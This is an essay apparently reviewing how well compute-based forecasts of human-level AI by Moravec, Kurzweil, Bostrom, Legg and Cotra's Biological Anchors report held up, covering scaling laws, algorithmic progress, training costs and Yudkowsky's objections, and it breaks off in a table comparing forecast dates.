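When a commentator named David Villa suggested spending $20 million or more to reach human-level AI early, Moravec replied that it would take at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people saw a need for it. He preferred to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". He also mentioned that "Microsoft or someone else" might give its researchers much more computing power, which he thought would speed up the work somewhat. Microsoft began building supercomputers for OpenAI about two decades later.

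Concentrating computing power seems to have helped more than Moravec expected, since the most capable models come from the companies with the most of it. But these companies paid for it by raising new money rather than firing researchers. They also hired thousands of people, so they had more of his "lottery tickets" too, and their success doesn't show what ten people with the same machines would have achieved.

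Some of the most valuable ideas also came from fairly modest experiments. In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They trained the larger of their two main versions in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. This is much closer to Moravec's picture of many researchers experimenting on ordinary equipment, though others then needed far larger computers to find out how much the design could do.

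### The image-recognition breakthrough of 2012

The clearest case of faster computers reviving an old idea is AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet was essentially a much larger version of the convolutional networks of the 1980s, and it learned by backpropagation.

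The training took five to six days on two graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each. It required roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken a 1-MIPS computer about 16,000 years and a 500-MIPS computer of 1998 more than 30 years. Researchers in the slow decades therefore could not have discovered by experiment how well this method works on photographs. The price of the hardware also fits Moravec's argument that AI would advance when ordinary researchers could afford enough computing power.

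But AlexNet also needed some newer training techniques and 1.2 million labeled photographs from a collection that first appeared in 2009. Researchers given the same two graphics cards in 1990 would still have had to collect the photographs.

Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, thinks the main bottleneck has changed since then. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the period from 2026 onward another age of research, give or take a few years. If he is right, computing power determined the pace of progress for only part of that time.

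### Scaling laws

Historical cases are hard to interpret because computers, methods and data all improve together. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the same kind of network many times with different amounts of computation. They usually compare the results by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more training compute, larger models and more data. The curve has roughly this form:

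L = E + a / C^α

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the constants a and α to their results.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found an α of 0.093 in their own experiments. At that value, ten times as much computation removes about 19% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much computation. A 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which used different data, found an α of 0.154. At that value, halving the loss would take about 90 times as much computation.

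These experiments are much stronger evidence than Moravec had that more computation improves performance, provided there is enough data. Developers have also used far more computation. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the training compute of notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year, or doubling about every six months.

But the curve doesn't show where a model reaches human level. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Yudkowsky remarked in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The forecasters had tried to locate human level using estimates of the brain's computing power, and scaling laws offer no replacement for those estimates.

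### Separating computing power from better methods

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* tried to separate the contributions of computing power and better methods by comparing 231 models of different ages and sizes. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the results, better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for about 60% of the combined gain and better methods for about 40%.

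Gundlach and colleagues then looked for the improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements and the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so some of them overlap.

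The larger savings appeared only with more computation. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one. Extending the two curves to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Developers also learned to balance model size against the amount of data, which saved another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

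If they are right, the contributions of computing power and ideas can't be neatly separated, because the best idea was worth much more to people with large computers. This helps Moravec's argument, because growth in computing power made a good method far more valuable without any further discovery. But it also means that his account of brute power making up for a poor design is too simple. Developers who had kept using LSTMs would have needed about four more years of growth in training compute, at 4.1-fold a year, to make up for a factor of 352. On a fixed budget, with the speed per dollar of graphics processors doubling every two and a half years, they would have waited about 21 years.

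The figure of 352 is uncertain, partly because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

Researchers also disagree about how much this dependence on scale matters for future progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that even much better algorithms may bring limited gains until developers have enough training compute to use them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that many methods work better at larger scales but thinks this is probably only a small drag on progress. He argues that AI companies likely measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which is too short a period for compute growth to inflate the result very much.

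Better data may have contributed more than either new designs or new training methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public model designs and data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Data improvements made training 12 times more efficient, while model improvements made it 3.7 times more efficient. The models were small, trained with at most 10^19 FLOP, and larger ones may be less sensitive to data quality. Patel and Han think model research helped mainly by making larger amounts of computation usable, since big training runs tend to break down in ways that small ones do not. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may come from better data, though it warns that some estimates in this area could be wrong by nearly a factor of ten.

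The researchers Hanson described, who thought AI was limited by what programs knew, were partly right, because data has proved important. But they wrongly expected that people would have to enter most of the knowledge by hand.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity, a form of loss, of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

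The slow period is a useful test of Moravec's claim. Mowshowitz notes that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The figures cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that they leave out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns to solve problems and write code.

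Much of the progress came from this second stage. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

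Reasoning models gave developers another way to turn computation into ability, which required both a new method and the machines to run it. These models write out long chains of working before they answer, so they need much more computation per question, and reinforcement learning requires additional computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was on a par with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

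The faster fall in 2026 has several possible explanations. The simplest, according to gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used the computing power it already had. If so, OpenAI had run into the kind of bottleneck that Moravec conceded to Hanson, where the machines are available but researchers can't yet make good use of them. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. The loss figures alone don't show how much of the fall came from more computation and how much from better methods.

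### The mechanisms they expected

Moravec was right that companies would train AI on big central computers and then copy the results, which is how they now produce language models. He had seen a small version of this in the speech and text programs of the 1990s, where each customer's copy came already trained. He was also right that programs would learn more of their content from examples as they grew.

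He wrongly expected methods other than neural networks to do the learning. He wrote, in the exchange that Hanson opened, that more specialized methods seemed much superior to neural nets for robots. He argued that the brain has to work with masses of slow components, whereas a computer has fast serial processors and does not need to copy that design. Neural networks running on highly parallel chips later became the dominant approach.

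His view of where intelligence comes from was half right. He thought McCarthy and other pioneers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought, and he expected machines to develop animal senses and movement first. Language models instead learn largely from text, which is mostly a record of conscious thought, and they could prove theorems before robots could do the laundry. But the models did need the enormous amounts of computation and data that he said the pioneers had overlooked.

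Bostrom was partly right that backpropagation scales badly. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model ten times larger should also get about ten times as much data, so it needs roughly a hundred times the computation, but developers could afford this. Bostrom also objected that backpropagation needs a correct answer for every output, which he thought would be hard to supply outside narrow tasks. Ordinary text supplies these answers, because a model can be trained to predict the next word in a document and checked against the word that actually follows.

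Neuroscientists had not worked out the brain's learning rules by 2012, the date he had guessed. One candidate was Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest that year, learned by backpropagation instead. But he was right that a network with little built-in structure could learn most of its skills from experience. He also foresaw that developers could copy a trained network's connection strengths into later systems without repeating the training.

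The reverse-engineering of the brain that Kurzweil expected has contributed very little to AI. Convolutional networks owe something to studies of the visual cortex from around 1960, but these long predate the detailed scans he was counting on, and the transformer is not modeled on a brain circuit. Researchers could in principle still finish the reverse-engineering by 2029, as he predicted. AI developers are no longer waiting for it, so his date for AI could prove right even if his date for understanding the brain is decades too early.

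Legg was about half right about computing power. He wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that it was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" in whether human-level AI was possible, but it was still an issue for the methods that later succeeded. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2009 ran at about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s and would have needed more than five years to train GPT-3, a model still far from human level. Legg also wrote, more accurately, that growth in computing power would remain important because faster computers would help researchers search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones.

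His forecast of methods was better than the other three's, because he looked to machine learning for a substitute for the cortex. He allowed ten years for this, and by the end of that period, in 2019, deep neural networks were used for most work on vision and speech, although deep belief networks, one of his main candidates, had fallen out of use.

Legg also thought reinforcement learning could be an important part of human-level AI, although many people had told him it had nothing to do with the subject. Leading developers now use it for the second stage of training. He was encouraged by evidence that the brain uses temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a learner keeps correcting its predictions of future reward. But computer scientists had developed this method before neuroscientists found signs of it in the brain, so the brain research mostly made him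 more confident in an existing AI method.

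## What the forecasts left out: training, spending and better algorithms

The date formula gives the year in which a fixed sum buys a computer as fast as the brain. It leaves out the computation needed to train the machine, growth in what companies will pay, and algorithmic progress, which lowers the computation needed for a given level of performance. Omitting training makes the forecast date too early, while omitting the other two makes it too late, so the errors partly cancel.

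### A lifetime of learning

People take about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, to reach their full working ability. In that time, a brain running at Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second performs 10^23 operations. A computer of the same speed would also need 30 years. A developer who wanted to finish in three months would need about 125 such computers. One of the factory supercomputers that Moravec imagined for training robots could do the work in about 12 days, but he gave no date or price for such machines.

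AI developers reached 10^23 early. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated that DeepMind used about that much computation in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, at a cost of roughly $1 million. The higher brain estimates imply larger totals, but developers have now passed those too:

| Brain estimate | Operations in 30 years | When a training run reached this size |
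|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10^14 ops | 10^23 | 2019 (AlphaStar) |
| Kurzweil, 2 × 10^16 ops | 2 × 10^25 | 2022 (GPT-4) |
| Bostrom's upper estimate, 10^17 ops | 10^26 | By 2025 |

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 5,000 lifetimes of computation at Moravec's rate, but only five at Bostrom's upper estimate. Grok 4 was not human-level AI, so one lifetime's computation is not enough with current methods. Kurzweil's and Bostrom's high figures look excessive as speeds for running a model, but they are closer to what training has required.

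A model can use about as much computation in training as a person's brain does in a lifetime, yet learn in a very different way. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of text, needed about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is three lifetimes of computation at Moravec's rate, but by Cotra's calculation a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read that much text. The computation is lower because GPT-3 is small. At human reading speed it runs at about 10^12 FLOP/s, a hundredth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it.

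### How far the errors cancel

Even one lifetime of training costs much more than $1,000. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* estimates costs by dividing the total FLOP by the speed a chip achieves in practice and multiplying by the rental price. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, and a run the size of Grok 4's costs about $700 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data, which also put the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, up from under $1 million a decade ago.

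Suppose a forecaster had taken 2030 as Moravec's hardware date and corrected it for training and spending. The table uses a doubling time of 18 months and a budget of $500 million, which is about 250,000 times Moravec's $1,000 adjusted for inflation.

| Correction | Effect on the speed per dollar needed | Doublings | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 30 years of computing into three months | 125 times more | +7.0 | 10.5 years later |
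| Use 5,000 lifetimes of computation, as for Grok 4 | 5,000 times more | +12.3 | 18.4 years later |
| Spend $500 million instead of $1,000 | 250,000 times less | −17.9 | 26.9 years earlier |
| All of these | 2.5 times more | +1.3 | 2 years later |

Correcting Moravec's forecast only for training would have moved the date to about 2059, and correcting it only for spending would have moved it to about 2003. Correcting for both gives 2032, so the two large omissions almost cancel.

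The match depends somewhat on how one counts the money. The $500 million pays for a few months' use of the machines, whereas Moravec's $1,000 buys a computer outright. If a computer lasts four years, three months of use costs a sixteenth of its price. Adjusting for this moves the corrected date six years earlier, to about 2026.

The cancellation is also less impressive than it looks, because the size of a training run depends on its budget. Grok 4 used 5,000 lifetimes of computation because that was roughly what several hundred million dollars could buy in 2025. A calculation that starts from both numbers should therefore give a date near 2025. That is when a company could afford to train Grok 4, which is little evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. If human-level AI needs 100 times as much computation, the same budget would not buy it until ten years later. Nobody knew in 1998 how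 many lifetimes of computation human-level AI would need, and the full number is still unknown.

Bostrom's forecast benefits much less from this cancellation because he had already assumed a very expensive machine. Fitting a lifetime's computing into three months takes the same seven extra doublings, which add seven to ten years at his doubling times. His hardware dates of 2015 to 2024 therefore move to roughly 2022 to 2034. The cluster that xAI switched on in 2024 is fast enough at 16-bit precision, so the corrected range still includes the right year.

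### Growth in spending and better algorithms

Training compute now grows mostly because developers spend more, with cheaper chips contributing less. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Together, these trends roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in the training compute of leading language models since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from spending, which Moravec and Kurzweil held fixed.

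Algorithms have improved quickly as well. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) cites Epoch's estimate that they become about three times as efficient each year. This rate is uncertain, since the gain from a new method can depend on the size of the model, but even a rough figure makes a large difference:

| What improves | Growth per year | Time to make up a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
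| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years |
| Chip performance per dollar and spending | 5-fold | 1.4 years |
| Chip performance per dollar, spending and algorithms | 15-fold | 10 months |

A tenfold error in the brain estimate would therefore delay a forecast by nearly six years if only chips improved, but by less than a year at the recent combined rate. As long as the fast growth continues, the brain estimate matters less than it did in the original forecasts.

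Spending can't grow this fast for long. At 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $500 million in 2025 to $1 trillion by about 2031. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year already. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The leading companies have grown faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its computing power, but there is a limit to how large that share can get.

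Companies have also been training each model for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and predicts that runs will stop getting longer around 2027. A developer who trains one model for too long misses the chance to start again with better chips and methods. If spending and training time both level off, growth in training compute will again depend on how fast chip prices fall, as Moravec and Kurzweil assumed.

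Forecasting spending by judgment was not obviously better than ignoring it. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Training GPT-4 probably cost more than that in 2022. The median superforecaster also expected spending on the largest runs to double only about every eight years after 2024.

### Biological Anchors

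Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), often called Bio Anchors, combined training, spending and algorithmic progress in one model. This makes it a useful test of whether adding these quantities improves a forecast. Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, which is not quite the same as human-level AI.

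The model has four parts:

1. It starts with a range of estimates for the computation needed to train transformative AI using the methods of 2020.
2. It lowers this requirement each year to allow for algorithmic progress.
3. It projects how much training compute a developer can buy, based on chip prices and willingness to spend.
4. The probability that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of the range that a developer could pay for by then.

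To estimate the requirement, Cotra used six hypotheses, each based on some biological quantity. The hypotheses with the most weight assume a neural network that runs at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain. The computation needed to train it is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of attempts needed to train it, where K and α are constants fitted to experiments. H is the "horizon length", the number of seconds of experience in each attempt before the network gets feedback. It is very short for predicting the next word but may be years for running a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Raising H from one second to one day multiplies the requirement by 86,400, which is more than 16 doublings.

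| Hypothesis | Basis for the requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | About 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | In between | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback over hours or days | In between | 30% |
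| Long horizon | Feedback over months or years | About 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime hypothesis is closest to the calculation with Moravec's figures. Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by 10^9 seconds to get 10^24 FLOP. She then raised the median about a thousandfold, a choice she described as somewhat arbitrary. She did this partly because AI models need much more data than people do, and because evolution may give babies a head start in recognizing faces or learning language.

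She gave this hypothesis only 5%, partly because many companies could have paid for a training run hundreds of times larger than AlphaStar's. If such a run could produce transformative AI, she reasoned, someone would probably have tried it. This was reasonable evidence against the lowest requirements, but it was weaker than it looked, because companies hadn't recognized by 2020 that spending hundreds of times more was worthwhile, and they soon did.

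Alexander's *Biological Anchors* reports that the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Its median is at least a decade later than the main dates of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, although it included factors that their forecasts left out. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

### What went wrong

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was a little too high, but it was far closer to actual spending than the superforecasters' forecast. Using the tournament's inputs for spending, chip prices and algorithms would have moved her median from about 2050 to about 2090.

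Alexander (2026), in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, mainly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had said this was the part of the model she had "spent the least time thinking about". Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. By the end of that period, a model needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for a system that nobody has built, and because such a system might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

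Her rate was about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch later estimated threefold. Over ten years, this difference compounds to a factor of more than 4,000. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, while large gains remained at the frontier.

Correcting the error also shows that the lifetime hypothesis was probably too optimistic, though its long tail allows for higher requirements. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is already a hundred times the hypothesis's median. At recent growth rates, developers would reach the short-horizon median during 2027.

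### Correcting the model

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a revised model in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. It tracks what share of economic tasks AI can automate as "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows. With Davidson's settings, the model projected full automation of the economy around 2040. Crox then updated the model with newer data.

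Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Crox's report instead compares about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model with about 12-fold in Epoch's data. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in training compute, not counting better algorithms, so he may have repeated the number by mistake.

Alexander's figures imply that underestimating algorithmic progress caused about three-quarters of the error in the growth rate. Crox's imply that it caused about half, and that underestimating the growth of training compute caused the rest. In Crox's version, Davidson had training compute growing a little under twofold a year, when the true rate was at least fourfold, and algorithms improving 1.3-fold a year, when the true rate was threefold.

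Alexander also writes that Epoch's numbers move the model's date to 2030. In Crox's calculations, they move it only to late 2034. To get closer to 2030, Crox had to make a second change, to the amount of effective compute that full automation requires:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Requirement, in FLOP with 2022 methods | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 10^36 | About 2040 |
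| 12-fold | 10^36 | Late 2034 |
| 2.5-fold | 2 × 10^32 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | 2 × 10^32 | Late 2028 |

Lowering the requirement made a bigger difference than correcting the growth rates. Crox based the new requirement on his judgment that 2024 AI systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% automation to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Crox estimated the effective compute of the 2024 systems at about 10^27 FLOP and extrapolated from there. He acknowledged that lowering the requirement was more debatable than updating the growth rates.

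His final forecast also allows for slower growth as training becomes more expensive. His central scenario puts full automation in 2027 or 2028, his conservative scenario puts it in 2035, and the mean date is 2030. His aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every task by the end of 2026, has not come true.

Davidson's addition may be starting to matter. According to Globaia's summary, METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI help with research caused about 80% of the speedup, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute. When METR included other companies' models, the speedup was only 1.4-fold.

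### Good method or offsetting errors

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was good but that a few wrong inputs made the result inaccurate. Much of the evidence supports him. Developers improved AI by steadily increasing effective compute, and they built the huge data centers her spending forecast implied. Forecasters could also have avoided these errors by measuring the growth rates better at the time.

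But the corrected date of 2030 doesn't confirm the method. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so Alexander compares the date with what people now expect, and fast progress has also changed those expectations. The brain-based requirement did poorly too, since Crox cut it by a factor of 5,000 using evidence about AI systems and no new evidence about the brain.

Daniel Kokotajlo also got a median of about 2030, but he changed only the training requirement and kept Cotra's other inputs, including her assumption of slow algorithmic progress. Because different corrections can lead to the same date, a median of 2030 doesn't show which input was wrong.

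*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the requirement was the hard part, and that averaging several poor estimates only hides the problem. If five numbers are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and their product is typically off by a factor of about 4.6. This cancellation doesn't help if the estimates are unrelated to the quantity being estimated. Alexander points out that Cotra's highest and lowest hypotheses balance each other, and that using only the medium-horizon one hardly changes the result, though he grants that this may have been luck.

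Another objection in the critique is that Cotra's model left out the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier generations each used about 100 times as much as the one before. One reader replied that adding computation at the answering stage soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long.

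For the older forecasts, offsetting errors seem the better explanation. Moravec left out both a training requirement and growth in spending, and his hardware date was close to the corrected one. Cotra added a very large training requirement, but her allowance for better algorithms was much too small to balance it. When two errors cancel, fixing only one makes the forecast worse. However, offsetting errors explain Moravec's hardware date better than the AI dates, which also depended on judgments about software.

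One advantage of a more complete model is that other people can find its mistakes. Crox could replace Davidson's growth rates one at a time and see how far each change moved the date. Kurzweil's 2029 date, which stayed the same when his hardware numbers changed, can't be corrected in a similar way. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended a looser use of Cotra's model in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He valued the model for setting rough limits on the date, so he could agree with most of the criticisms and still find it useful.

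Some later forecasters have kept using effective compute but stopped comparing AI to the brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. AI Futures Project still had to guess how much is enough, in this case how long the tasks must be before AI can replace a company's programmers. In a 2026 update, it added a version based on measurements of how much AI speeds up people's work.

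## Luck, selection and hindsight

Moravec's hardware date came out roughly right partly because his omissions offset each other. Yudkowsky makes a more basic objection. He thinks no one can derive a date for AI from computing power, so a forecaster who gets the year right this way has been lucky.

### The three-factor objection

Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date depends on three quantities:

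- H, the computing power available in a given year
- K, how much people know by then about building minds
- R, the computing power needed to build AI at each level of knowledge

AI becomes possible in the first year t in which

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Available hardware (H) rises, and the hardware requirement (R) falls as knowledge (K) grows, so the two should eventually cross. Forecasters can plot H from price lists and benchmark scores, but they have no comparable graph for K and know almost nothing about R. Estimates of the brain's computing power apply to the design that evolution produced, and engineers will build something different.

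A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose hardware doubles every 18 months:

| Shortfall at the start | How fast the requirement falls | Years until the lines cross |
|---|---|---|
| Millionfold | Not at all | 30 |
| Billionfold | Halves every three years | 30 |
| Trillionfold | Halves every 18 months | 30 |
| Millionfold | Halves every 18 months | 15 |
| Trillionfold | Not at all | 60 |

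A forecaster who projected hardware perfectly could therefore still be wrong by decades about the date of human-level AI. The dates in the first three rows are also the same for different reasons.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to work out the date of the disaster, because nobody knows today's minimum.

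He also compares computing power with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one expects AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. In his view, brains and AI systems use computation as differently as they use energy, so neither comparison is better than the other. This goes too far, because laptops have run on about 20 watts for decades without becoming intelligent, whereas neural networks improve predictably when developers train them with more computation. Computation is therefore a better basis for forecasts than energy, but it doesn't follow that the brain's computation is the right threshold for human-level AI.

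His best evidence is how much AI's use of computers has changed. When Moravec wrote *Mind Children*, programmers usually wrote a chess program and then ran it, with no separate training phase that used millions of times as much computation as a single run. As late as 2007, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the answers of 107 models. Its makers had no standard way to put the same effort into one large model and get a better result. Moravec could not have learned today's training requirements from any graph available in 1988.

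Yudkowsky's own guesses show how hard it is to predict which methods will work. In 2021 he doubted that "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, would lead to progress, and many large models now work this way. He also suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Developers have gone well past that level, but they changed the training as well as the scale, so their results don't quite test his guess.

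### Replies to the objection

Carl Shulman replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that AI progress depends on computing power, human research effort and time, and that a forecaster should model all three but give most attention to the one that changes most. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the labor devoted to AI has grown by only a few. Faster hardware also leads to some software progress, since researchers adapt their methods to the machines they have.

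Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that even a constant number of researchers produces a growing stock of algorithms. She asked whether the search methods of old chess programs could match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with any reasonable amount of extra computation. Another commenter, Mark Xu, replied that each algorithm improves with more computation only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range over which more computation helps.

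In Paul Christiano's chess comparison, whether hardware or software seems to matter more depends on the target level of play. He estimated that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computing power than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of that computing by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to matter more for that target. But software seems to matter more for reaching the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs can't reach it on any realistic machine. The second comparison is probably more relevant to human-level AI, because no existing program has reached that level.

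For his main use of hardware, Shulman suggested spreading probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude of computation that AI might require, then treating AI as more likely to arrive when developers are moving through them quickly. This does not require an exact value of R. Suppose the training requirement lies between 10^23 operations, one lifetime at Moravec's rate, and 10^41, Cotra's figure for evolution. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers cross about 4% of those 18 orders of magnitude annually. If only chip prices improve, at 1.49-fold a year, they cross about 1%. The method gives a probability for each year instead of a date, and it explains why Shulman put extra weight on the decade after 2021.

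Shulman also thought Moravec's method was looking "pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". He granted that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts and that chip prices had fallen more slowly than Moravec and Kurzweil expected. But an AI boom that relied heavily on computation was under way, at roughly the scale Moravec had pointed to.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky used the hardware calculation as a soft upper limit. He argued that once developers can afford a brute-force route to AI, someone will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky answered that the brute-force route might not work at all. Karnofsky's argument suits Cotra's large training requirements better than Moravec's estimate, which can't serve as an upper limit because home computers and training runs have both passed the levels it implies and human-level AI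 has not arrived.

Karnofsky also defended Moravec's record. He thought it was fair to compare the forecast with most people's intuition, which he summed up as "This is nowhere close to happening, ignore it." By that standard he called the forecast impressive, which is generous given that his own median for transformative AI was about 2060, some 40 years after the latest date he credited to Moravec. Both he and Yudkowsky were also judging a date around 2010, which Moravec had given for hardware, not AI.

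Christiano thought anyone who says a method never works should first say which alternative worked better, and he believed forecasts of this type had done relatively well. Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, corrected the essay on how precise Moravec claimed to be. The imaginary Moravec in Yudkowsky's dialogue says two tenfold errors would shift his date by about seven years. Finnveden found that Moravec wrote in his book that a thousandfold error would shift the arrival of fully intelligent machines by "a mere 20 years", which implies a doubling time of two years.

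### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky offers another explanation for why these dates look reasonable, citing a law he credits to the writer Charles Platt that any forecast puts AI about 30 years after the day it is made. Thirty years sounds neither reckless nor dull, and few people will still be checking the forecast by then. Forecasters could settle on 30 years without noticing, then choose values for the uncertain inputs that lead to it.

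Platt's original remark seems to have been less exact. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge reported it in a paper for a NASA symposium, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added that, according to Platt, AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. Platt was complaining that such forecasts keep failing, not saying that they all use the same interval. Vinge tied his own forecast to calendar years, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

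From 1998 the thirty-year rule gives 2028, with no brain estimate and no chart of computer prices. The table compares it with the dates that forecasters gave:

| Forecast | Date for AI | Years ahead | Thirty-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 1989 at the latest | 11 | 2008 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 2028 | 40 | 2018 |
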